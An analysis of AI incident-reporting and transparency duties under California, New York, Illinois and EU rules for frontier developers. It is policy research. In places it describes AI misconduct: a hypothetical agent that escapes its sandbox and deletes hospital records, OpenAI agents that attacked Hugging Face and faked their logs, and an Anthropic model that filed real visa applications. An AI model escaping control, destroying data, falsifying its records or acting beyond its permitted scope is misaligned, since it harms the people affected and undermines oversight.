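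| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory needs only to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. It can miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances. The Code probably means calendar days, since it specifies business days for some other deadlines.

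Signatories have five times as long to report a death as to report a failed power grid. One possible reason is that infrastructure failures and cyberattacks can spread quickly, while linking a single death to a model may take longer.

After the initial report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Resolving an incident means taking measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If this took a year, the final report might arrive 14 months after the incident, but the AI Office would already have received about 13 updates. A signatory can cover several similar incidents in one series of reports if they happen close together, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

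For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, the only binding deadline is "without undue delay". Such a provider could take seven days to report a cyberattack without automatically breaking the law, but it should expect to justify the delay. The AI Office would probably compare those seven days with the five the Code allows.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, providers can use the Commission's template to show that they comply with the Act itself, and the template's fields follow the Code. A non-signatory that uses the template will therefore give much the same information as a signatory.

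"Undue delay" could also mean less time than the Code allows. If a provider knows on the first day that its model caused a death and that others are in danger, waiting until the tenth day would be hard to defend. Signatories face some of this risk too, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### A hospital incident, hour by hour

Suppose that in 2027 a developer is using its newest model as an agent for its own research. The model exceeds every compute threshold and is already on sale in the three states and the EU. The developer has signed the Code.

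At 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent escapes its restricted environment and enters the network of a hospital in Belgium. That afternoon it deletes the patient records and every backup. A doctor who can't look up a patient's allergies prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient suffers a serious injury. The developer learns all this over four days.

| Time | What the developer learns | Deadlines that start |
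|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. (hour 0) | Nothing | None |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. (hour 24) | Network logs and news of the outage suggest that its agent was probably responsible | Code |
| Wednesday, noon (hour 52) | The hospital describes the injury and the lost backups, and says the agent is still changing drug doses | All the state deadlines |
| Friday, 8 a.m. (hour 96) | Its investigation confirms that the agent caused the injury | None, unless a state deadline requires certainty |

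On Tuesday, the developer knows about an outage but not about an injury, so the state deadlines don't start yet. Under the Code, the event already looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days.

On Wednesday, the hospital's news about the backups shows that the disruption is irreversible, so the two-day limit now applies. It runs from Tuesday morning, when the developer became aware of its model's involvement, which leaves only 20 hours. The agent is also still endangering patients, so the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. None of the three laws requires that authority to be in its own state, so one call to the Belgian emergency services might satisfy them all.

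| Report | Due |
|---|---|
| Initial report under the Code | Thursday, 8 a.m. (hour 72) |
| 24-hour warning | Thursday, noon (hour 76) |
| New York and Illinois | Saturday, noon (hour 124) |
| California | Thursday of the third week (day 18) |

If the state deadlines ran only from Friday's confirmation, New York's report would be due the following Monday at 8 a.m. and California's on day 20. Illinois's report would still be due on Saturday, because on Wednesday the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief.

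### When the starting point matters more than the length

Small changes to the hospital case can move the deadlines by days or weeks. If Tuesday's news had mentioned the injured patient, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would have fallen at 8 a.m. on Friday. The developer became certain at that same moment, so it would have had to prepare its report while still investigating.

Suppose the developer takes three weeks from Wednesday to reach a formal determination. If New York's 72 hours started only then, the report would be due on day 27. California's report would be due on day 18 if the developer discovered the incident on Wednesday. New York's 72-hour deadline would then fall nine days after California's 15-day deadline.

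The incidents of 2026 show the limits of any deadline that depends on what a developer knows. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, so even a one-hour deadline would not have led OpenAI to report the attack while it was happening.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case that took months to become public. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. This was probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody suffered an injury. Even if it had been, the state deadlines would not have started until Anthropic noticed it.

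A company that monitors its models poorly may have fewer incidents to report. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies how to report incidents. California and New York require large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but the reporting sections don't specify where any developer must look.

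### Could one report serve everywhere?

A developer could write one document that contains everything the four regimes require in an initial report. The Code's list is much longer than the states' lists, but it leaves out two items that the states require.

| Content | State reports | Initial report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Yes, with start and end dates |
| Why the event qualifies as an incident | Yes | No |
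| Whether it involved internal use | Yes, though Illinois includes this only in its form | No |
| What happened | Short statement | Chain of events, harm and victims |
| Which model, and evidence of its involvement | No | Yes |
| The developer's response and its advice to the authorities | No | Yes |
| Root cause and related patterns | No | Later reports |

In the hospital case, the developer could prepare this document by Thursday morning, with a paragraph explaining to the states why a loss of control that injured someone qualifies. The Code lets signatories leave gaps in an early report as long as they record what they don't yet know. The developer would still have to submit the document separately to each authority.

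A developer's lawyers might prefer to send the states a shorter report than the one sent to the EU. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the states' reporting sections contain no similar assurance. A detailed account of failed safeguards could help an Attorney General build a case, and in Illinois it would go straight to that office. The EU template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out.

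### Accepting federal reports

California, New York and Illinois can each accept a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, though Illinois can do so only if the standard also requires independent audits. A developer that opts into the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaches state law. Developers that opt in must still send New York a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government.

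After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Immediate disclosure would be stricter than any of the state deadlines, but the states can designate only a law, regulation or guidance document, so a verbal demand would not qualify.

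Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the same month. A voluntary document could in principle qualify as guidance, but only if its reporting standards were at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### Early warning or better facts?

A fast report is useful mainly because the authorities can still act on it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days. If OpenAI had discovered it on the first day, New York's deadline would have fallen during the attack and California's 11 days after it ended. California's deadline is hard to reconcile with SB 53's findings, in which legislators said that timely reporting would keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks".

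Early reports can also be wrong. In the first few days, a developer may not know whether its model, a customer's software or a human attacker caused the harm. In the Hugging Face case, evidence that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs became public only in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI said its models were responsible. That was too late for a report due within either 72 hours or 15 days. Writing a report also takes engineers away from containing the incident, and an agency that receives many false alarms may overlook a serious incident.

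Data-breach law offers a way to make incident reports both fast and accurate. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and it can supply the details in stages. Experience with this rule suggests that a 72-hour deadline is workable for large companies, but it doesn't establish how much harm faster reports prevent.

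Under American securities rules, listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they can't delay that decision unreasonably. New York's reasonable-belief test similarly limits a developer's ability to postpone reporting by deciding slowly, provided that the earlier of New York's two deadlines applies.

The Code's combination of a quick first report, regular updates and a final analysis seems better than any of the state systems. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but the reporting sections don't require it to. California can wait up to 15 days for a short statement and might never receive an explanation of the cause. New York gets the first report sooner but might never receive an explanation either.

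Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California could do this by requiring follow-up reports, without shortening its deadline. New York may be able to move faster, because DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require a second report after a developer finishes its investigation.

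## What must developers publish or file when nothing has gone wrong?

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a short version of the model report. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice write two much longer documents, which they send to the AI Office and mostly don't publish. The Code therefore gives the regulator more information than the state laws do, but gives the public less.

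### The documents and their due dates

| Document | First due | Later versions | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (states) | When the developer's duties begin | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report (states) | By the time a new model is deployed | With each substantially modified version | Public, with redactions |
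| Internal-use summary (states) | Normally every three months | Same schedule | State agency |
| Safety framework (Code) | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if problems appear | AI Office; public summary only if necessary |
| Model report (Code) | By the time the model goes on the market | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office; public summary only if necessary |

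The Code's dates apply only to signatories. The AI Act sets no comparable timetable for other providers.

### The states' frontier AI framework

A framework in California or New York must cover ten matters:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- reducing the risks that those tests reveal
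- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow these procedures
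- managing the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither law requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough. A developer could probably satisfy the list's item on outside parties by explaining that it rarely uses them.

Large frontier developers must review the framework at least once a year, but they don't have to publish anything if they decide it needs no changes. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore adopt a weaker safeguard on June 1 and leave the old framework online until July 1. Neither law specifies which version the developer must follow in the meantime, though an Attorney General would probably try to enforce the published one.

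### Transparency reports

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

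Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that many laboratories already publish with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. The laws set no minimum length for the summaries. California encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports. New York's law doesn't include this encouragement.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

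Companies often give their own staff more powerful versions of a model than they give customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request, and internal systems that can change the company's code or start new training runs. Outsiders are unlikely to notice problems with these systems because no customer uses them.

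California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summaries go through the secure portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and in New York they go to DIGIT. Neither law requires developers to include the test results behind a summary. Kwon and Casper regard this as a serious weakness because the agency has no independent way to check what it receives.

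Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. In the New York State Assembly's text of the amendment, it covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't apply, though a court would probably conclude that legislators meant to protect them.

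### The Code's framework and model report

The Code's safety framework covers many of the same topics as a state framework, including risk thresholds, safeguards and responsibilities within the company. Unlike either state, the Code also requires the company to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far.

A signatory confirms its framework when its managers have given the required approvals. It must do this no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever comes first. It must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. After the model's release, the signatory must assess the framework at least every 12 months, each time recording any failures to follow its own rules and the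 reasons for them.

The model report is where the Code goes furthest beyond the state laws. According to the European Commission's text, a report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with safety margins
- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one
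- the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message)
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples let the AI Office see what the model did in a test instead of relying on the company's description. In a California transparency report, a company could summarise the same test as "below our risk threshold" and leave readers no way to judge whether the test was any good.

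The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that promptly sends an interim report can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification for releasing the model but can leave out the test results. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail. The European Commission requires providers to submit documents through EU SEND, a secure file transfer platform.

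### How much the public sees

California and New York let developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Neither state requires them to submit the full version, although an investigator could presumably demand it.

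Under the Code, the company gives the AI Office its framework and model report unredacted, except that it can remove anything from the model report that a national security law requires it to. It publishes summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. A signatory could reasonably decide that publication is rarely necessary, so Europeans may learn more about a model from its California transparency report than from anything published under the EU rules.

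### Small differences in wording

The state laws mostly share one text, so lawyers have paid attention to the few places where the words differ.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each matter | "In detail" how it "handles" each matter | How it "approaches" each matter |
| Alternative to a three-month schedule | Developer specifies it | Developer requests it and DIGIT must agree | Developer specifies it; the agency probably must agree |
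| Protecting internal-use summaries | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" | "All necessary precautions" |
| Sharing a model without deploying it | For development or evaluation | For development or evaluation | Also for research |

Gluck suggests that the difference between "approaches" and "handles" may not be substantive, though "handles" might signal that New York expects companies to say more about what they do in practice. The words "in detail" seem more important. A framework that says only "We engage external experts where appropriate" describes an approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't describe in detail how the company handles it, because a reader can't tell who the experts are, what they can test or when the company calls them in.

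More detail also creates more commitments, because a large developer must follow its own framework. In California, this gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the text general. New York's law calls for more specific text with the words "in detail". If DIGIT or a court treats those words as a real requirement, a company that publishes one framework for both states would probably have to write it to New York's standard. Companies can only guess how much detail would be enough until DIGIT makes rules or a court interprets the phrase.

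A California developer can choose its own "reasonable" schedule for internal-use reports by telling Cal OES in writing, without anyone's agreement. If it chose to report every six months, Cal OES could object but couldn't impose a different schedule, and the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that six months was unreasonable. In New York, the three-month schedule applies unless DIGIT accepts another one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes all three laws as requiring these reports quarterly "or otherwise agreed", which fits New York but not California.

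The Illinois text lets the developer specify a schedule "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean either that the agency must agree to the schedule or that it must agree only to the updates.

The choice between "necessary" and "reasonable" precautions would matter mainly if someone leaked or hacked the summaries. A more practical difference is that New York's law expressly lets DIGIT share internal-use summaries with other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General, while Illinois's sharing clause covers only incident reports.

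### What triggers a new document

In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report when it *deploys* a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means giving an outside party access to use, change or copy it, or to build it into other software, but giving it to an outside laboratory for safety testing doesn't count. A private release to ten business customers is a deployment, so the developer must publish a report even though the model isn't public.

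Neither law defines "substantially modified"; each developer sets its own criteria in its framework. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed a lot, but the company could treat each day's change as too small to require a disclosure. The same could happen with a model on sale, though customers might notice the changes.

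Under the Code, changes to a model lead to an updated model report instead of a new one, because the Commission still regards it as the same model. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can all do this.

A company might let a released model operate a web browser and reason for ten times as long, without changing the model's weights. Under the Code, if this materially changes what the model can do, the company must reassess the risks and update its report before customers get the new features. In California and New York, the company could argue that no new report is due because it has changed the product around the model rather than the model itself. The Code's trigger follows risk more closely, but it still depends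 on the company's judgement about what is material.

Signatories must also update their reports on the most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if they can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

### A model used internally for four months

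Companies commonly use models before releasing them. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release. The paper also cites an estimate by the research group METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer that has signed the Code and already has frameworks in place notifies the Commission about a new model on January 4, 2027. On March 1, its staff in California and New York start using the model to write product code and help design its successor. The company releases the model worldwide on July 1.

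| Date in 2027 | California and New York | Code |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Nothing | Confirmed framework that covers the model |
| March 1 | Review of risks and safeguards, if internal use is "extensive" | Model report, only if internal use counts as placing on the market |
| March 31 and June 30 | Confidential summaries, on a calendar-quarter schedule | Nothing |
| July 1 | Public transparency report | Model report, or an interim one |

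The public receives no report on the model before July in any of the three jurisdictions. Cal OES and DIGIT each receive two summaries, assuming the company has assessed the risks. But if the company had told Cal OES that it would report at the end of each January and July, the agency would receive its first summary a month after the release. DIGIT could refuse such a schedule in New York.

The company's duties on March 1 depend on the word "extensively", which neither state defines. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much they rely on it or how much access the model has. Fifty researchers who let a model run experiments unsupervised could create more risk than 5,000 employees who use it to draft emails. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must describe the company's risk assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use as well as before release.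 However, the framework doesn't have to state that a particular model is already in use.

It is also unclear whether the July transparency report must cover the four months of internal use. Gluck reads the laws as requiring companies to publish summaries of their internal-use assessments. The text gives this reading some support, since the report must summarise risk assessments made under the framework, which covers internal use. But legislators created a separate confidential channel for internal-use summaries, which would make little sense if companies had to publish the same information. Kwon and Casper treat the public reports as tied to external release, which seems the better reading. If the company never released the model, it would never owe a transparency report.

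In the EU, the model report could be due on March 1 instead of July 1 if internal use counts as placing the model on the market. Pistillo calls this an open question and considers Recital 97 of the AI Act the strongest argument for coverage. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which could include the provider's own use. The recital exempts some purely internal processes but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Kwon and Casper think most models in serious internal use would be covered.

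On the other hand, the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and "placing on the market" is an odd description of a company using its own software. The staff in this example also work in the United States, so it is harder to argue that the company has put anything on the EU market. The company would probably treat July 1 as its deadline. Its report would then have to describe how it had used the model, including in developing other models, so the AI Office would learn about the four months of internal use after they had ended.

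### What New York could add

Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's rulemaking authority as broad. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the law, and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples are information about what happened after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frontier AI frameworks to DIGIT.

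The last example could matter even though the frameworks are already public, because DIGIT might ask for the unredacted versions, which would bring New York closer to the EU. It could also try to define "extensively", set out what "in detail" means for each of the ten matters, or require developers to report their training compute. All of these appear consistent with the law's purpose, but a developer could challenge a demand that went well beyond its existing duties. It might argue, for instance, that the power to "consider" new requirements does not include the power to impose them, though the general power to adopt rules makes that argument fairly weak.

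California would need new legislation for most of these changes, so the two states may require quite different paperwork in a few years, even if their laws look nearly identical today.

### Illinois's audits and machine-readable summaries

Illinois requires the same framework, transparency report and internal-use summary. From 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check these documents. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

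The Illinois General Assembly's text gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

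Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits, expects these audits to involve judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. The statute requires a narrower assessment of whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" outside testing, the company could pass the audit without doing any. An audit would reveal much more about a company whose framework commits it to particular tests and safeguards, because the auditor could check whether staff carried them out.

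This gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague, and Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". Still, the audit would help show whether a company follows its framework. In California and New York, a company could publish an excellent framework and ignore half of it, and the state might find out only through a whistleblower or an accident. The Code requires companies to assess their own compliance and often to use outside evaluators, but those evaluators test the model and don't audit whether the company followed its framework.

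Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". If every company used the same data fields, a researcher could automatically compare test results across dozens of models. But the law doesn't prescribe a format, and a company might argue that an ordinary web page qualifies because software can read its text. Without a common standard, the requirement may only save researchers some copying.

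## When does each duty begin, and what happens to models already released?

The EU's duties began on August 2, 2025, California's on January 1, 2026, and New York's begin on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but two of its duties begin a year later. The EU gave providers two extra years to bring models already on the market into compliance. The state laws have no such extension, but they require a transparency report only when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one.

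| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for models new to the EU market |
| January 1, 2026 | California's duties |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the EU duties, including with fines |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's duties; Illinois's duties except frameworks and audits; yearly reports by Cal OES |
| August 2, 2027 | EU duties for models on the market before August 2, 2025 |
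| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's frameworks and audits; yearly reports by DIGIT |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for Illinois's first official report |

Companies had different amounts of warning. California's governor signed SB 53 only 94 days before it took effect, while developers have had about nine months to prepare for the final version of New York's law. The EU's AI Act entered into force a year before its duties for general-purpose models began, but the Commission published its guidelines on those duties 15 days beforehand.

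### Conflicting dates for New York

Some early commentary gives the wrong start date for the RAISE Act. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, gives July 1, 2027. The alert describes the law before legislators replaced its text, and includes a yearly audit that the current law doesn't require. The firm may also have been working from an earlier print of the bill, since the alert cites A6453-A, while the later amendment identifies the signed bill as A. 6453-B.

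The July date doesn't match either version of the law. The first version was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026. The amendment, as published by the New York State Assembly, replaces those words with "January 1, 2027". Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, gives the same date, and the New York State Senate lists the whole article as effective from then.

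Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, eight days after the original start date. On a literal reading, the original text was in force for those eight days, though this seems to have had no practical effect.

### Which Illinois duties wait until 2028

Summaries of the Illinois law are harder to reconcile because they group its duties differently. A table in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists "disclosure" under 2027 and "framework/audit" under 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine adds whistleblower protection to the 2027 group. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) opens by giving January 1, 2027 as the date for the whole act. Readers can easily be left unsure when incident reports and transparency reports begin.

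The Illinois General Assembly's text applies the 2028 date only to publishing and following a framework and to hiring an auditor. The section on ownership statements has its own start date of January 1, 2027. Transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the ban on false statements have no separate dates, so they begin when the act takes effect, also on January 1, 2027.

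During 2027, a large frontier developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise risk assessments made under its framework, although Illinois doesn't yet require the developer to have a framework. In practice, the developer will already have one because California requires it.

It is less clear whether the developer can be penalized for breaking that framework in 2027. The duty to follow it begins in 2028, but the clause that penalizes failing to do so has no start date. The Attorney General could argue that the clause already applies in 2027, though a court would probably read the two provisions together and apply penalties only from 2028.

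Illinois also gives newly large developers extra time before the audit duty begins, but no extra time to publish a framework. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, so its audit duty begins on March 31.

### What the EU's 2026 amendments changed

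In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law delays "key obligations", according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), but it doesn't give developers of general-purpose models more time.

The delays apply to high-risk AI systems. Rules for systems used in areas such as hiring now begin on December 2, 2027, and rules for AI in certain regulated products begin on August 2, 2028.

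The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends both articles that set the Act's timetable but leaves the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Article 113 sets the date on which each part of the Act begins. The regulation changes points (a) and (c) but not point (b), under which the duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Article 111 covers products already on the market. The regulation rewrites its paragraph on high-risk systems and adds one on AI-generated content, but does not change paragraph 3, which contains the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

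Under the new paragraph on AI-generated content, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until December 2, 2026 to start marking the output as artificial if the systems were on the market before August 2, 2026. This duty applies to finished products such as chatbots. It is separate from the duties for the models behind them, but the two could be confused because they affect many of the same companies.

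The Omnibus removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. It does so on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect and don't need this kind of approval. This eliminates one way the Code of Practice might have gained force beyond its signatories.

### The EU's extension for older models

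A provider that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act for that model. The extension depends on when the provider first offered the model in the EU, so it doesn't apply to a model launched in the United States in June 2025 and in Europe that September.

Many well-known models have the later deadline. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP predates the cut-off, so the models on it that were already available in Europe qualify. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a likely example.

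The extension covers an older model for its entire lifecycle, and the European Commission counts a provider's later versions from the same initial training run as one model. A provider could therefore release improved versions of a 2025 model until August 2027 without yet having to meet the Act's duties for any of them, as long as they all came from that model's initial training run.

An outside company that modified the same 2025 model in 2026 heavily enough to become a provider itself would probably not get the extension, because it would be offering the modified model for the first time after the cut-off. The original provider could do far more additional training and still keep the extension.

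The transition clause refers to all the obligations in the Act and makes no exception for incident reports, so if an older model contributed to a death in March 2027, its provider could argue that the Act did not yet require a report. A company that has signed the Code might report the death anyway, and refusing would look bad, but the legal duty is doubtful until August.

Under the guidelines, providers also don't have to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" data, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if finding that information would be disproportionately difficult. They must disclose and justify these cases in their copyright policy and public summary of training content.

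A provider that withdraws a model before August 2027 may never have to comply for that model. Two years is a long time in this industry, so the extension could permanently exempt many models. Open-weight models are less straightforward because people can keep using downloaded copies after the provider withdraws them. If Meta stopped offering Llama 3.1 405B, for example, it is unclear from the transition clause whether Meta's duties would continue.

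### The EU's first year without fines

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EU duties applied to new models but the Commission could not enforce them. It could still decide which models posed systemic risk. It also expected providers that were already training or planning such models on August 2, 2025, for later release in the EU, to notify it within two weeks.

The European Commission used the year to work with companies on compliance. If a signatory to the Code did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and not as having broken the Code. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model and accepted that outside evaluators were still developing their methods.

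This leniency was partly necessary for practical reasons, since the final guidelines and Code appeared only weeks before the duties began. It also gave companies a reason to sign the Code, because the promise of good faith applied specifically to signatories.

The guidelines say that from August 2, 2026 the Commission will enforce the rules against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A missing safety framework is a continuing breach, so a provider that still lacks one then could face a fine. A late incident report from March 2026 is harder to classify because the delay can't be undone. The Commission might treat it as a breach that ended before its enforcement powers began, although the duty to report without undue delay already applied.

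### How the state laws treat older models

The California and New York laws set no separate deadline for older models and provide no period of cooperation before enforcement. Whether a duty applies to a model released before the law took effect depends on how that duty is worded.

| State duty | Does it apply to models released before the law began? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes |
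| Report critical safety incidents | Yes |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, if the company assesses risks from using the model internally |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, for new statements |
| File an ownership statement (New York and Illinois) | Yes, if the company still develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state |
| Publish a transparency report | Only if the developer substantially modifies the model |

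A developer's framework must apply to its "frontier models" regardless of when it released them. The incident rules also cover any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. If someone steals the weights of a 2025 model and the theft leads to an injury in 2027, the developer must report it in all three states.

The duty to publish a transparency report, by contrast, arises when a developer deploys a "new" frontier model or a substantially modified one. Continuing to sell an old model doesn't trigger it, and signing up another customer probably doesn't either. But a model that a company used only internally before the law took effect would still be new when the company first released it.

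It is less clear whether developers must report incidents that happened before a start date but were discovered after it. If a model injured someone in December 2025 and its developer discovered this in February 2026, California's 15 days would run from discovery, so the text supports a duty to report even though the injury happened before the law took effect. The developer could object that this applies the law retroactively. The state could reply that it is regulating only what the developer did after the discovery, which seems the better argument.

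The same question will arise in New York from January 2027. If a developer learns enough in November 2026 to report an incident, it will have no duty to report it then, and the 72 hours will have passed before the law begins. But New York's text mentions a determination as a separate starting point, so a developer that formally determines in January 2027 that the event was a critical safety incident could still owe a report, and a cautious developer would file one.

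In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while the Illinois definition covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one. A company that finished training its only frontier model in 2025 could argue that the Illinois law doesn't apply to it because it no longer trains any. This argument is unlikely to help the major laboratories, which train new models continually.

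### Three models from one developer

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and has three models, each trained separately from scratch with more than 10^26 operations. For each model, sales began or will begin on the same day in the three states and the EU.

| Model | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, June 2025 | Framework and incident duties from January 2026 | Framework and incident duties from January 2027 | Incident duties from January 2027; framework from January 2028 | All duties by August 2, 2027 |
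| B, March 2026 | All duties at release | Same as model A | Same as model A | All duties at release; fines possible from August 2026 |
| C, February 2027 | All duties at release | All duties at release | All duties at release except the framework, from January 2028 | All duties at release; fines possible immediately |

If the developer was already planning model B on August 2, 2025, the Commission expected the developer to notify it by August 16, seven months before the model's release. California required a transparency report in March 2026. New York will never require one for the original version of model B, but this makes little practical difference because New Yorkers can read the California report online.

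The developer can probably use one transparency report for model C in all three states if it puts the risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires.

No state has required a transparency report for model A, and the EU has not yet required a risk assessment for it. Suppose that in April 2027 the developer uses reinforcement learning to make model A much better at biology and computer security. If this is a substantial modification under its own framework, the developer must publish a transparency report in all three states, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. This would be the first transparency report required for model A, almost two years after its release.

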